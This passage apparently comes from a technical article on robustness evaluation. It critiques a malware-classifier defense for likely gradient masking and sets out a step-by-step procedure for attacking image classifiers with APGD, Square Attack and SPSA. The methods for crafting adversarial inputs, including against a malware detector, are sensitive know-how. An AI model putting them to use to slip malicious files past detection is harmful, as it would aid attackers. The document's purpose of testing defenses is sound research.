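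When a video's score is the maximum of its frame scores, a gradient-free attack on that score would have the same problem as a gradient-based one. Changing any frame except the highest-scoring one doesn't affect the video's score until that frame's score becomes the highest, so the queries return no information. NES and PGD would then agree for a reason unrelated to robustness. Giving both attacks the separate frame scores fixes this.

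*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) limits both its threat model and its experimental setup to gradient-based attacks. The classifier uses 2,381 numerical features to decide whether a program is malicious. The defense rounds these features more coarsely when the classifier is uncertain, to multiples of 16 at the coarsest, and estimates the uncertainty from ten passes with random units switched off. It therefore combines rounding with randomness, two of the properties for which RobustBench excludes models.

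As precautions, they pass gradients through the rounding step as if it weren't there during the attack, and they include APGD. But they attribute the defense's good result against Carlini and Wagner's attack to the "gradient disruption" that rounding causes, and then conclude that the robustness is genuine. Disrupted gradients point to masking instead. A gradient-free attack could test for masking if it changes features by more than the rounding increment and averages repeated queries. Attacking the classifier without the defense and testing the resulting files on the full system would take even less work.

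### A procedure for evaluators

The following steps avoid most of these problems. They assume full access to the model.

1. Prepare the model. Switch off dropout, classify the same images twice and compare the outputs. Read the logits directly, before any layer that alters the scores. If the outputs still vary, average them and expect a weaker check.

2. Run the strongest gradient attacks first. Use at least APGD with cross-entropy and with a targeted margin or DLR loss, and save the result for each image.

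3. Run Square Attack with the margin loss on the images that survive. For images the size of CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries are a reasonable start. At 224 × 224 pixels, AutoAttack's squares would still be 13 pixels wide after 10,000 queries, so use several times as many there and let the squares shrink further.

4. Add SPSA if the model rounds its input or its loss has ripples. Try several widths, at least one of them larger than the rounding step. Use at least a third as many directions as there are input values, or about 260 for a 28 × 28 greyscale image. If the input is as small as 784 pixels, measuring the slope of each pixel separately takes only 1,568 queries and avoids the noise of random directions.

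5. Plot how many images survive against the number of queries. A curve that is still falling at the end means the attack has not finished. A flat one may only mean that the squares have become too small to matter, so repeat the run with twice the budget and a stretched schedule.

6. Test whether the gradient-free attack could have succeeded at all. Plant an adversarial example in the model, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, and see whether the attack finds it. If it doesn't, disregard its failure to beat the gradient attacks on the real model.

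7. Count the images that only the gradient-free attack broke. On adversarially trained networks, this is usually no more than about 2 in 1,000, which also matches AutoAttack's warning threshold. Use at least 1,000 images, since a count of zero among 1,000 still allows a true share of 0.3%. Report robust accuracy over all attacks combined, image by image.

8. If the count is higher, examine those images. Check whether the gradient there is zero, and try more steps, more starts and other losses. Then start the gradient attack halfway between the original image and the adversarial example that the gradient-free attack found. If it succeeds from there but not from the original, the gradients near the original are leading it astray, and more varied starting points may help. Run any improved gradient attack on the whole test set.

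9. If no gradient attack reaches these images, look for the component responsible and replace its derivative, or attack the network without it and test the results on the complete model. If that fails too, only queries are left. Keep increasing their number until the curve levels off at two successive budgets, and publish the curve with the final figure so that readers can judge how far it might still fall.
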